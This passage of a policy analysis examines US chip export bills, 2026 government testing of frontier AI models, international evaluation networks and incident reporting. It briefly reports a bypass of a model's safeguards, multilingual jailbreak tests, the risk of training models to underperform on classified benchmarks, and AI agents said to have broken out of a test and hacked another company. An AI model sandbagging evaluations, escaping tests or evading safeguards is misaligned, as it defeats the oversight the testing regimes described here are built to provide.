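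Presidents of both parties had backed the basic idea, so presidential opposition does not explain the first three years of delay. Cloud companies objected to the cost and to the effect on foreign customers. Commerce also had to work out how a company could recognise a dangerous training run without inspecting its customers' data, a hard problem for an office with few engineers. Limited capacity and a difficult design problem fit this case better than the number of sign-offs.

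### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would help the government find out where exported chips end up. When lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, they said the necessary technology existed. The chipmakers' trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version that month.

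Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, disputed this. He said people from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips and a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could track its chips. Foster has an interest in the bill, Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. But the bill also allows inspections or company statements in place of location signals from the chip, and neither needs new hardware. This weakens the technical objection, at least to the bill as a whole.

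In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, compares the texts and finds that the committee's version already had longer deadlines than the original. Rehman suspects pressure from industry. Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, so a bill that became law at the end of 2026 might not affect any chips until the end of 2027, two and a half years after its introduction. In one respect the text is well designed for speed. Commerce must act "in consultation with" the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, so it has to hear their views but does not need their sign-off.

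Supporters then used the tactic that Bowen called packaging. They tried to add the act and two other chip measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, as Chow reported in July (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The House approved its version of the bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). By mid-October the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's version, but the full Senate had not (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

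Allegations emerged in November that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that the allegations made the chip measures more likely to pass (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026).

On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, since the leaders of both houses had already agreed. As of 5 December, both houses still had to pass the final defence bill and the president had to sign it.

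The bill's history gives each of the first three views some support. One committee chair could hold up a measure that the leaders of both houses had accepted, as the Oakland argument would predict. But the number of sign-offs was the same in October as in December, and the prospects were much better. One scandal made agreement easier for many lawmakers at once, so their answers were clearly linked.

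A year earlier, in 2025, supporters tried to put a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, into the defence bill. Faisal reports that Nvidia lobbied to remove it, with White House backing, and it was dropped. Both attempts used the same kind of bill and faced much the same sign-offs in Congress. The measures were not identical, but the most visible difference between the attempts was the opposition. At a hearing in December 2026, Senator Jim Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his bill and now claimed to support it.

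Packaging the measures together also weakened one of the others, the MATCH Act, which restricts sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. Negotiators replaced its ban on servicing certain machines in China with a requirement for US permission.

The third measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Its supporters spent months trying to win over the last person who could stop the bill, which would itself create a new way to stop exports. Anyone who fears the exports more than the lost sales can consistently support adding a veto over exports while trying to overcome one on the bill.

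### Easing the controls

In January 2026 the administration relaxed its policy on exporting some advanced chips to China. BIS, which used to refuse licences by default, now judges each application on its merits if the exporter meets conditions on security, testing and production. The change did not need a vote in Congress. Other departments may have argued about it in private, but they all answer to the same president, who wanted more chip exports.

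The Chip Security Act had been in Congress for 19 months by December 2026. The administration, however, can tighten controls alone, as well as loosen them. It restricted some companies' chips in April 2025. In November 2026, six days after Reuters reported on the Nvidia allegations, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reported an interim final rule, a type of regulation that can take effect before the agency has considered public comments.

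The larger difference is that a statute takes much longer to pass than a regulation but is harder to undo. An administration can issue a regulation quickly, and it or its successor can drop it almost as quickly, as happened with the Diffusion Rule. People who want chip controls to outlast one president may therefore find a statute worth the extra sign-offs.

Even the January easing did not take effect all at once, because each sale still needed a licence from BIS, which was already overloaded. By April, Bloomberg was reporting that the bottleneck there threatened the president's plan to sell more AI chips abroad. The Chip Security Act would add to the office's work, since BIS would probably have to choose the tracking methods, write the requirement and handle reports of missing chips.

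## US testing of models before release in 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. That skill could help a hospital repair its systems or a criminal break into them, and the US government had to decide what role it wanted in the release of such models. On 2 June President Trump signed an order for voluntary testing, after calling off a first signing in May. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

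The government already did some testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that by early May, Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntary agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department.

### The cancelled signing

Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that officials from several departments spent weeks negotiating the order. Commerce wanted to keep the lead on testing, which the intelligence agencies also wanted, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was running much of the response to Mythos. The draft invited companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated support.

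Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May in front of the heads of leading AI companies. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. David Sacks, an investor who had stepped down as the White House's AI adviser in March, had called the president that morning. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to him in the last hours. None of the three had a formal role in approving the order. Sacks had attended briefings on it that week and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it, so his agreement would have seemed secure the day before.

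Sacks feared that voluntary testing would work like a licence and slow down new models, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Trump told reporters that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, conceded that taking part delays a company's release and that officials who help to choose the early users can favour some firms over others. They thought the order was still justified because frontier models pose serious cybersecurity threats. They also argued that if the order were dropped, the government would get access through back channels, with no settled rules.

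The calls may not have decided the matter. One of Axios's sources said that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, the one person with a formal veto may never have wanted to sign. Semafor's sources attribute more influence to the industry, and describe a campaign that also worked through sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

The revised order came out 12 days later. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, finds two notable changes from the May draft. The review window fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The agencies also had to consult the commerce secretary, whereas the draft had named only the director of the standards institute that houses CAISI. Sacks dropped his opposition once the window was shorter, according to the Brennan Center's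 *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to the vice president, thought Sacks had succeeded in delaying the order but lost the larger fight, because the rest of the text was much the same.

The order's supporters had in effect followed two of Bowen's tactics, persistence and reducing the policy, and had given up two-thirds of the window. That may have reduced testing less than it seems. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention a recent three-month period in which companies released six models, or about one every 15 days. If all models released at that rate went through review, a 90-day window would mean testing six at once, each getting a sixth of the testers' time. A 30-day window would mean testing two at once, each getting half. Either way, each model would get the equivalent of 15 days' work from the whole team. The longer window helps when releases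 bunch together, and it gives software makers more time to fix the flaws that a model finds.

### The testing procedure

The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave three bodies 60 days to set up the procedure: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and Commerce, but did not need their sign-off. The procedure has four steps:

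1. The agencies write classified benchmarks, which are standard tests of how well a model can carry out cyber operations, and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether to designate it a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
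4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can, for example, protect critical infrastructure.

For any one model, only the developer and the government have to agree, and a single official decides on the designation. The order states that its testing section does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance. It also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

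If the government has not finished after 30 days, the developer can apparently go ahead. The Brennan Center adds that a company releasing a model against the government's wishes could face legal and financial trouble. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that the 30 days run only until the release to trusted partners. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long these partners can have exclusive access, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

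The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the benchmark as the order's main achievement, because a compulsory system would need a way to measure when a model has become dangerous. Sacks also thought the voluntary procedure might make a compulsory one easier to build, but this worried him.

The order came with no new money, and one of the three agencies, CISA, was poorly equipped to carry it out. The Brennan Center reports that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and had no Senate-confirmed leader.

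### The letter of 12 June

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, the version open to the public. The requirement applied worldwide and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it shut off both models for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones.

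Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's review, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It was an "is informed" letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that BIS, the Commerce bureau that handles chip licences, can use such a letter to impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without asking for public comments. BIS had already used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

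Other people were involved informally. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models with Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. But no other department seems to have had a formal veto over the letter, and the 2 June order had given Commerce only a consulting role in testing.

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One is a BIS rule that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

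It is doubtful that either provision covers the use of a model over the internet. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is hard to say what has left the country when a user sends a question and receives an answer, because the user never gets the model's weights or source code. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, the earliest from 2009, that treated remote access to software as outside the export rules. Congress was also considering a bill to bring remote access under those rules, which suggests that many legislators thought the law did not yet cover it. In Commerce's favor, foreign laboratories can partly copy a model by asking it huge numbers of questions, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the fear of military use a factual basis. But that fear concerned a few countries, and the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

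Anthropic had few ways to get an independent review. It could apply for a licence, but BIS would decide on the application. It could also sue, but the 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from the general statute on court review of federal agencies, so a challenger has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic complied and negotiated. On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada filed the lawsuit that Mayer Brown describes.

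An early round of talks ended without a result, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls, but only for Mythos 5. Four days later he withdrew the controls entirely, citing BIS's evaluation of the risks the models "now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the public had access to Fable 5 again by 1 July.

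### Was the letter justified?

The administration's case comes mainly from Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks says that a company trusted by both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown a way past Fable's safeguards that could turn the model into a cyber weapon. He says the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used the controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused.

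Anthropic described a narrow technique that had revealed a few minor flaws, all already known, and said other public models could find them too. It also said it had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US and British governments. According to the company, the government had offered only verbal evidence, and the letter gave no details of the national security concern.

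Amazon's warning deserves some weight because Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, stood to lose if the models went offline. There is also reason for suspicion, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. A former State Department legal adviser notes in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing an account of the threat and what a company must do about it.

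People who usually disagree about regulation criticized the decision. The free-market institute R Street asked whether the government could now switch off a model whenever somebody reported a flaw, since all software has flaws. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, written by people who want dangerous models controlled, objected that the decision followed no formal test or agreed threshold. Waiting for a second department's signature would have left a dangerous model online for longer if Sacks was right about the danger, but an independent reviewer with access to the evidence might have spared Anthropic's customers 18 days of disruption if Anthropic was right.

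### Two decisions with one signature each

| | Order on voluntary testing | Export-control letter |
|---|---|---|
| Formal signature | The president | The commerce secretary |
| Known informal influence | Officials of several departments, Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg | Amazon, through the treasury secretary |
| Who has to act | Several agencies, and any developer that volunteers | One company |
| Speed | 12 days from the cancelled signing to the signature, then 60 days to build the procedure | The company complied within hours |
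| If the developer refuses | No penalty under the order | Civil or criminal penalties |

Each decision needed one formal signature, which helps explain why both moved so much faster than the Chip Security Act, which had still not become law after 19 months in Congress. The number of signatures cannot explain why the order stalled on 21 May, because the formal procedure did not change that day. Instead, determined opponents reached the president. The opposition view predicts a stall in that situation, and it is also consistent with the order moving again once Sacks had his concession.

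An order that creates a lasting procedure for several agencies and a whole industry would probably take longer than a letter to one company, even if nobody opposed it. The order also affected several firms with friends in the White House, while the letter affected one that the administration was already fighting in court. Officials may have spent days or weeks preparing the letter. The decisions were also connected, since both were responses to Anthropic's models and Bessent had a part in each. Together they are good evidence that informal vetoes exist and can matter more than formal ones, but they don't show how often this happens.

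In late May, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that a government without an orderly process would overreach when a threat appeared. The letter came 17 days later. The cancelled signing did not cause the lack of a process, because even if Trump had signed on 21 May, the agencies would have had until 20 July to finish, which was too late for the dispute over Fable.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

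On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. The government had requested the limited launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

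OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, and the voluntary framework did not exist yet. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning institute, argues that the company had seen what happened to Anthropic and took the request as a threat. That is plausible, but OpenAI had supported the order in May and wanted compulsory evaluations, so it might have agreed anyway. It described the limited launch as a short-term step towards wider release while the government worked out a repeatable process. Because OpenAI did not refuse, the episode did not test whether the government had a real veto.

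Even without threats, a voluntary procedure can become hard to avoid. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, another law firm's guide, warns that the framework could become a standard of care, the level of caution a court expects of a responsible company.

The administration finished the framework in early August, close to the order's deadline, so the three agencies agreed on time. But it did not publish the framework, which CBS News reported was still secret on 10 September. A month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unknown, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether developers may share models with foreign governments.

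There are reasons to keep the tests and benchmarks secret. A developer who knows the tests could train a model to do badly on them and escape designation, and the benchmarks might reveal which kinds of attack worry the NSA most. Those reasons do not apply to deadlines, the names of the officials who decide, or the way to contest a decision.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but by early November the administration had declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many sign-offs the finished procedure requires or who is responsible when a model is late.

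### Who the testers answer to

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that officials had also told CAISI to pause its public reports on model test results while the agencies put the order into effect.

CAISI was in a weak position to resist. The government had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November. By then the office had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and still had no permanent leader. It received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

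In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to The Information, as cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The Associated Press then reported, citing two unnamed former government officials, that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others hope that working closer to the president will bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. A tester with direct access to the president can get a quick decision on a dangerous model, but the test is a weaker check on the release decision if the same office makes that decision and supervises the testing.

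Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the centre's duties are not set out in law. No statute protects the centre's independence either, so a president can replace its testers, or remove them, without a vote in Congress.

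## International agreements to evaluate AI models

Any state can refuse to join an international agreement because no president or court has authority over all the parties. One refusal stops an agreement that needs every member's consent, but if the willing members can go ahead without the others, a refusal only reduces the number of countries covered.

### Summit declarations

Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed separately that governments should help test new models before release.

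In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement on AI safety. China took part in the talks but did not sign. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain, which had signed in Seoul, declined. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The US vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech there. A year later, in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration.

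Two of the countries that matter most for AI did not sign the Paris statement, and a unanimity rule would have blocked its release. More governments signed the New Delhi declaration, but its commitments were voluntary. A host who follows Bowen's advice to reduce the policy can collect many signatures this way.

Whether a country signed is also a poor predictor of whether it gets to test models. Britain and the United States declined to sign in Paris, a few months after their institutes jointly tested two models before release. China signed at Bletchley and in Paris, but its government does not take part in those tests.

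### A treaty that needs five ratifications

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has produced a binding treaty on AI. It adopted the text in May 2024 after negotiations that included the EU and 11 other countries, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, followed by a three-month wait. It then takes effect on the first day of the next month, so if the last required ratification came on 15 January, the treaty would enter into force on 1 May.

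Requiring only five ratifications makes a single refusal much less harmful. Eighteen parties had signed by 9 December 2025, according to CADE's *Bosnia and Herzegovina signs Council of Europe’s AI Framework Convention* (2025). If each had an independent 50 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all 18 would ratify would be about 1 in 262,000, but the chance that at least five would ratify would be 98 percent, ignoring the condition about members. However, the treaty binds only the countries that ratify it.

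Even so, ratification has been slow. Irish Tech News reported that the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign in September 2024. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, two years after the text was ready, according to the Council of Europe (2026). That ratification required its own sign-offs, including a European Parliament vote that passed by 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from Council members. Canada, Japan and Israel were among those that had signed without ratifying, according to the Dutch Government Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which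 lists signatures up to June 2026.

The treaty requires its parties to assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not give any country the right to test another country's models, so even if every signatory ratified it, a government that wanted to examine an American model would still have to ask for access.

### The network of institutes

In 2023, Britain and the United States began to set up government institutes to test AI models. At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes. The network launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Italy and Germany had signed the Seoul agreement but were not among the ten. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) notes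 that the last place went to Kenya instead.

The founding mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) commits nobody to anything specific. It lists four priorities (research, testing, guidance and inclusion) and qualifies each with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". It contains no voting rule.

A dispute over the network's name gives some idea of how its members make decisions. By mid-2025 the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their own names, and in July the members discussed dropping it from the network's name too. The head of the South Korean institute said the proposal failed because some members opposed it (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). In December 2025 the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science,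 and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members seem to need something close to consensus on matters that affect them all. Although a name is a small matter, the sponsors of the change needed at least two attempts, which fits Bowen's point about persistence.

Agreement on substance took longer. By February 2026 the members had agreed on some general principles, including that evaluators should state their purpose in advance and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists these principles along with open questions, including what evaluators should publish or withhold. The institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*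 (2026) reports that the first detailed guide came in July 2026, 20 months after the launch. The network still had all ten members then.

### Three joint tests

The network's joint tests moved faster than its guidance.

| | First test, late 2024 | Second test, early 2025 | Third test, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Britain, Singapore and the United States | Every member except the United States | Every member except the United States |
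| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Unnamed models, some of them open |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages | Five kinds of harmful request in ten languages | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and hacking exercises |

In the first test, Singapore's institute initially found that Llama answered 89.9 percent of the mathematics questions correctly, several points below the British and American scores. The teams shared their code and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted answers in different ways. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent, close to the American 96.4. Duplication caught the mistake, as Landau expected it to, without giving any institute a veto.

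Some of the differences were deliberate. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that each team wrote its own instructions for the reading test, and that scores ranged from 73.3 in Britain to 82.7 in the United States. Under a legal pass mark of 80, the same model would have passed in the United States and failed in Britain.

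In the second test, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to see whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in languages such as Telugu or Swahili. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages, though within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and each institute checked the answers in the languages its staff knew.

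The third test covered AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger of two agents passed 46 percent of the fraud and leakage tasks on average and the smaller one 23 percent. These figures reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or by being unable to use its tools. The AI models that graded the agents disagreed with human graders in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the grader and the language. The results are rough because there were only 156 tasks per language and each was run once. Seah and colleagues say their main aim was to learn how to test agents.

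The second and third tests went ahead without the United States, although it was still in the network. American officials attended the July 2025 meeting, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and the hacking exercises in the third test used software that the American institute had written. A joint test can go ahead when a member stays out, whereas a few members could block the new name.

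The tests also did not require the hardest sign-offs. Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 are open-weight models that anyone can download, so no developer had to grant access. The tests helped the network improve its methods, but they produced no evidence that could have stopped a dangerous model from being released.

### Agreements between two parties

Britain and the United States went further as a pair, signing a memorandum on AI testing in April 2024. In August, the American institute made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to new models before release. The two institutes then tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before it came out in October, less than seven months after the memorandum. They assessed its biological, hacking and software skills and how well its safeguards worked. They also tested OpenAI's o1 before its full release in December.

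Even two institutes can find it hard to agree on a method. Institutes in South Korea and Singapore tested whether three AI agents leaked sensitive data during routine office work. Each institute ran 11 scenarios ten times on each agent, for a total of 660 runs. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that the best agent handled data safely throughout in 57 percent of its runs in Singapore's tests but only 35 percent in South Korea's. The institutes ranked the agents in the same order and attributed the gap to differences in their set-ups. Ten institutes would have 45 pairs of set-ups to reconcile instead of one. In July 2026 Canada and South Korea signed their own memorandum (Khan, 2026, *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement*).

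An agreement between one institute and one company has only two formal parties. Developers voluntarily give the British institute early access to their models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes the rules on access as fragmented and set ad hoc by the AI companies.

| Arrangement | Who has to agree | What it has delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Network test of released models | The institutes that choose to take part | Three tests and better methods |
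| South Korea and Singapore | Both institutes | One test, with the same ranking but different scores |
| Britain and the United States | Both institutes and the developer | Tests of two models before release in 2024 |
| British institute and a company | The institute, the developer and, in practice, the US government | Early tests of many models, with an interruption in September 2026 |

### Sharing models with allies

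The US government's informal veto became visible in September 2026, when the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported the request, citing Politico. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, and said it was working with the US government to widen access.

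*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had not submitted a model on two occasions within a month. A developer can also refuse for its own reasons, so outsiders may not be able to tell who made the decision.

The request had no legal force, but Anthropic had reason to take it seriously after the Commerce Department's letter in June. Read literally, that letter had shut British government testers out of Anthropic's newest models too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports that some people claim Anthropic provoked the letter by sharing a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, though the cause is disputed.

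A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. That is a sensible aim if a model is good at finding security flaws. But if the Americans use their full 30 days and the company releases the model the next day, British testers get no time with it before its public release.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the restriction, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. He said he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but he would not promise that the arrangement would last. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed," he said, as quoted in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*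 (Stan, 2026). The number of parties stayed the same throughout. Access stopped when one government objected and resumed when a minister persuaded it to relent, which supports both the opposition view and Bowen's advice to ask again.

It is still unclear whether the unpublished American testing framework limits sharing with allied governments. Conner raised the question on 13 October, after the reversal. The official quoted by Politico said that putting American review first had been the policy for "every new frontier model". Yet Anthropic says it spent weeks testing the safeguards of its Fable 5 model with both governments before launching it in June. The Americans may still have gone first, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested. The June order might also give the United States a head start of up to 30 days, if its undefined "trusted partners" include allied governments.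 If the framework does limit sharing, a later request to withhold models would apply an existing rule; if no rule exists, the White House could decide case by case whether each new model is shared.

### What a joint test of an unreleased model needs

Two institutes that have agreed to work together still need several sign-offs before they can test an unreleased model. The developer has to provide the model, usually with engineers to help run it, and the developer's home government has to allow the model to go abroad.

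Some tests also require clearance. The benchmarks under the June order are classified, so foreign testers could use them only if American agencies gave the testers security clearance and agreed to share the material. This favours small groups of close allies. Britain, Canada and Australia have exchanged intelligence with the United States for decades, but most of the network's other members have no comparable arrangement.

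The institutes must then agree on a method, which caused trouble even when testing models on school mathematics, and on what to publish. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards. In practice the network has been cautious. The report on the second joint test names both models but anonymizes their results, so a reader cannot tell which had the weaker safeguards. This may help members and developers agree, but it makes the findings less useful to anyone choosing a model.

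Even with fewer institutes, a test would still need the agreement of the developer and its home government. Suppose each institute agrees with probability 95 percent, the developer and the government agree with probability 80 percent each, and all the decisions are independent. A test involving ten institutes then has a 38 percent chance of getting every sign-off, and a test involving two has a 58 percent chance. If the developer and the government also became 95 percent likely to agree, the chance with ten institutes would rise to 54 percent, almost as large an improvement as dropping eight institutes.

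### Small groups and missing states

The British and American tests of 2024 are the best evidence that small groups move faster, but the comparison is imperfect because the developers were American and had already agreed to give the American institute access. Group size made little visible difference in tests of released models. The network finished all three of its tests within about ten months, two of them with nine participants.

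*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* argues that cooperation between states takes substantial resources and that not every AI issue needs it. It proposes four reasons to cooperate: harm that crosses borders, companies that move to the country with the weakest rules, governments with unequal capacity, and a need for compatible systems. The last two apply strongly to test methods. A country with few engineers can use methods developed elsewhere, and scores are comparable only if everyone measures the same thing. Sharing methods widely carries little risk, unlike sharing an unreleased model that can break into computer networks. If each institute that received such a model had a 1 percent chance of letting it leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 2 percent with two institutes and almost 10 percent with ten.

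A group of allies is therefore a reasonable choice for testing unreleased American models, but it leaves out China. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, describes Chinese models as near the frontier, cheaper and increasingly easy to deploy. It warns that unpredictable interruptions in access to American models push users towards Chinese ones. A testing scheme that covered only American models could do the same if it delayed their release.

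Outside institutes can test many leading Chinese models without China's consent, because the models are open-weight and anyone can download them. In September 2025, the American institute published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But such a test comes too late to prevent the release of a dangerous model, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

An agreement to hold back dangerous models would need China's consent. If only American companies had to wait, they would lose ground to Chinese competitors, and President Trump cited this worry when he called off the signing in May. An agreement among ten friendly governments would not remove that worry, even if they reached it quickly.

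The network could start small and admit more countries later. Germany, which missed a place in 2024, plans to set up an institute and bring it into the network, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. China would be much harder to admit. It would be joining a group whose methods others had written, and NIST (2026), the agency that houses the American institute, has said that the institute will use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests". If the network also requires near-consensus, members that do not want China could probably keep it out, and once admitted, China could block decisions that the present ten members would have accepted.

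## Schemes for reporting AI incidents

Legislators must agree to create a duty to report AI incidents, but each report after that needs almost no outside agreement. A developer can send one without a licence or a foreign government's consent, and the receiving agency does not have to approve anything. If the number of sign-offs were the main reason AI safety measures stall, incident reporting should work well once it is law.

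California's reporting law was in force in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company. A state official later said the law had not required a report.

### A breach below the threshold

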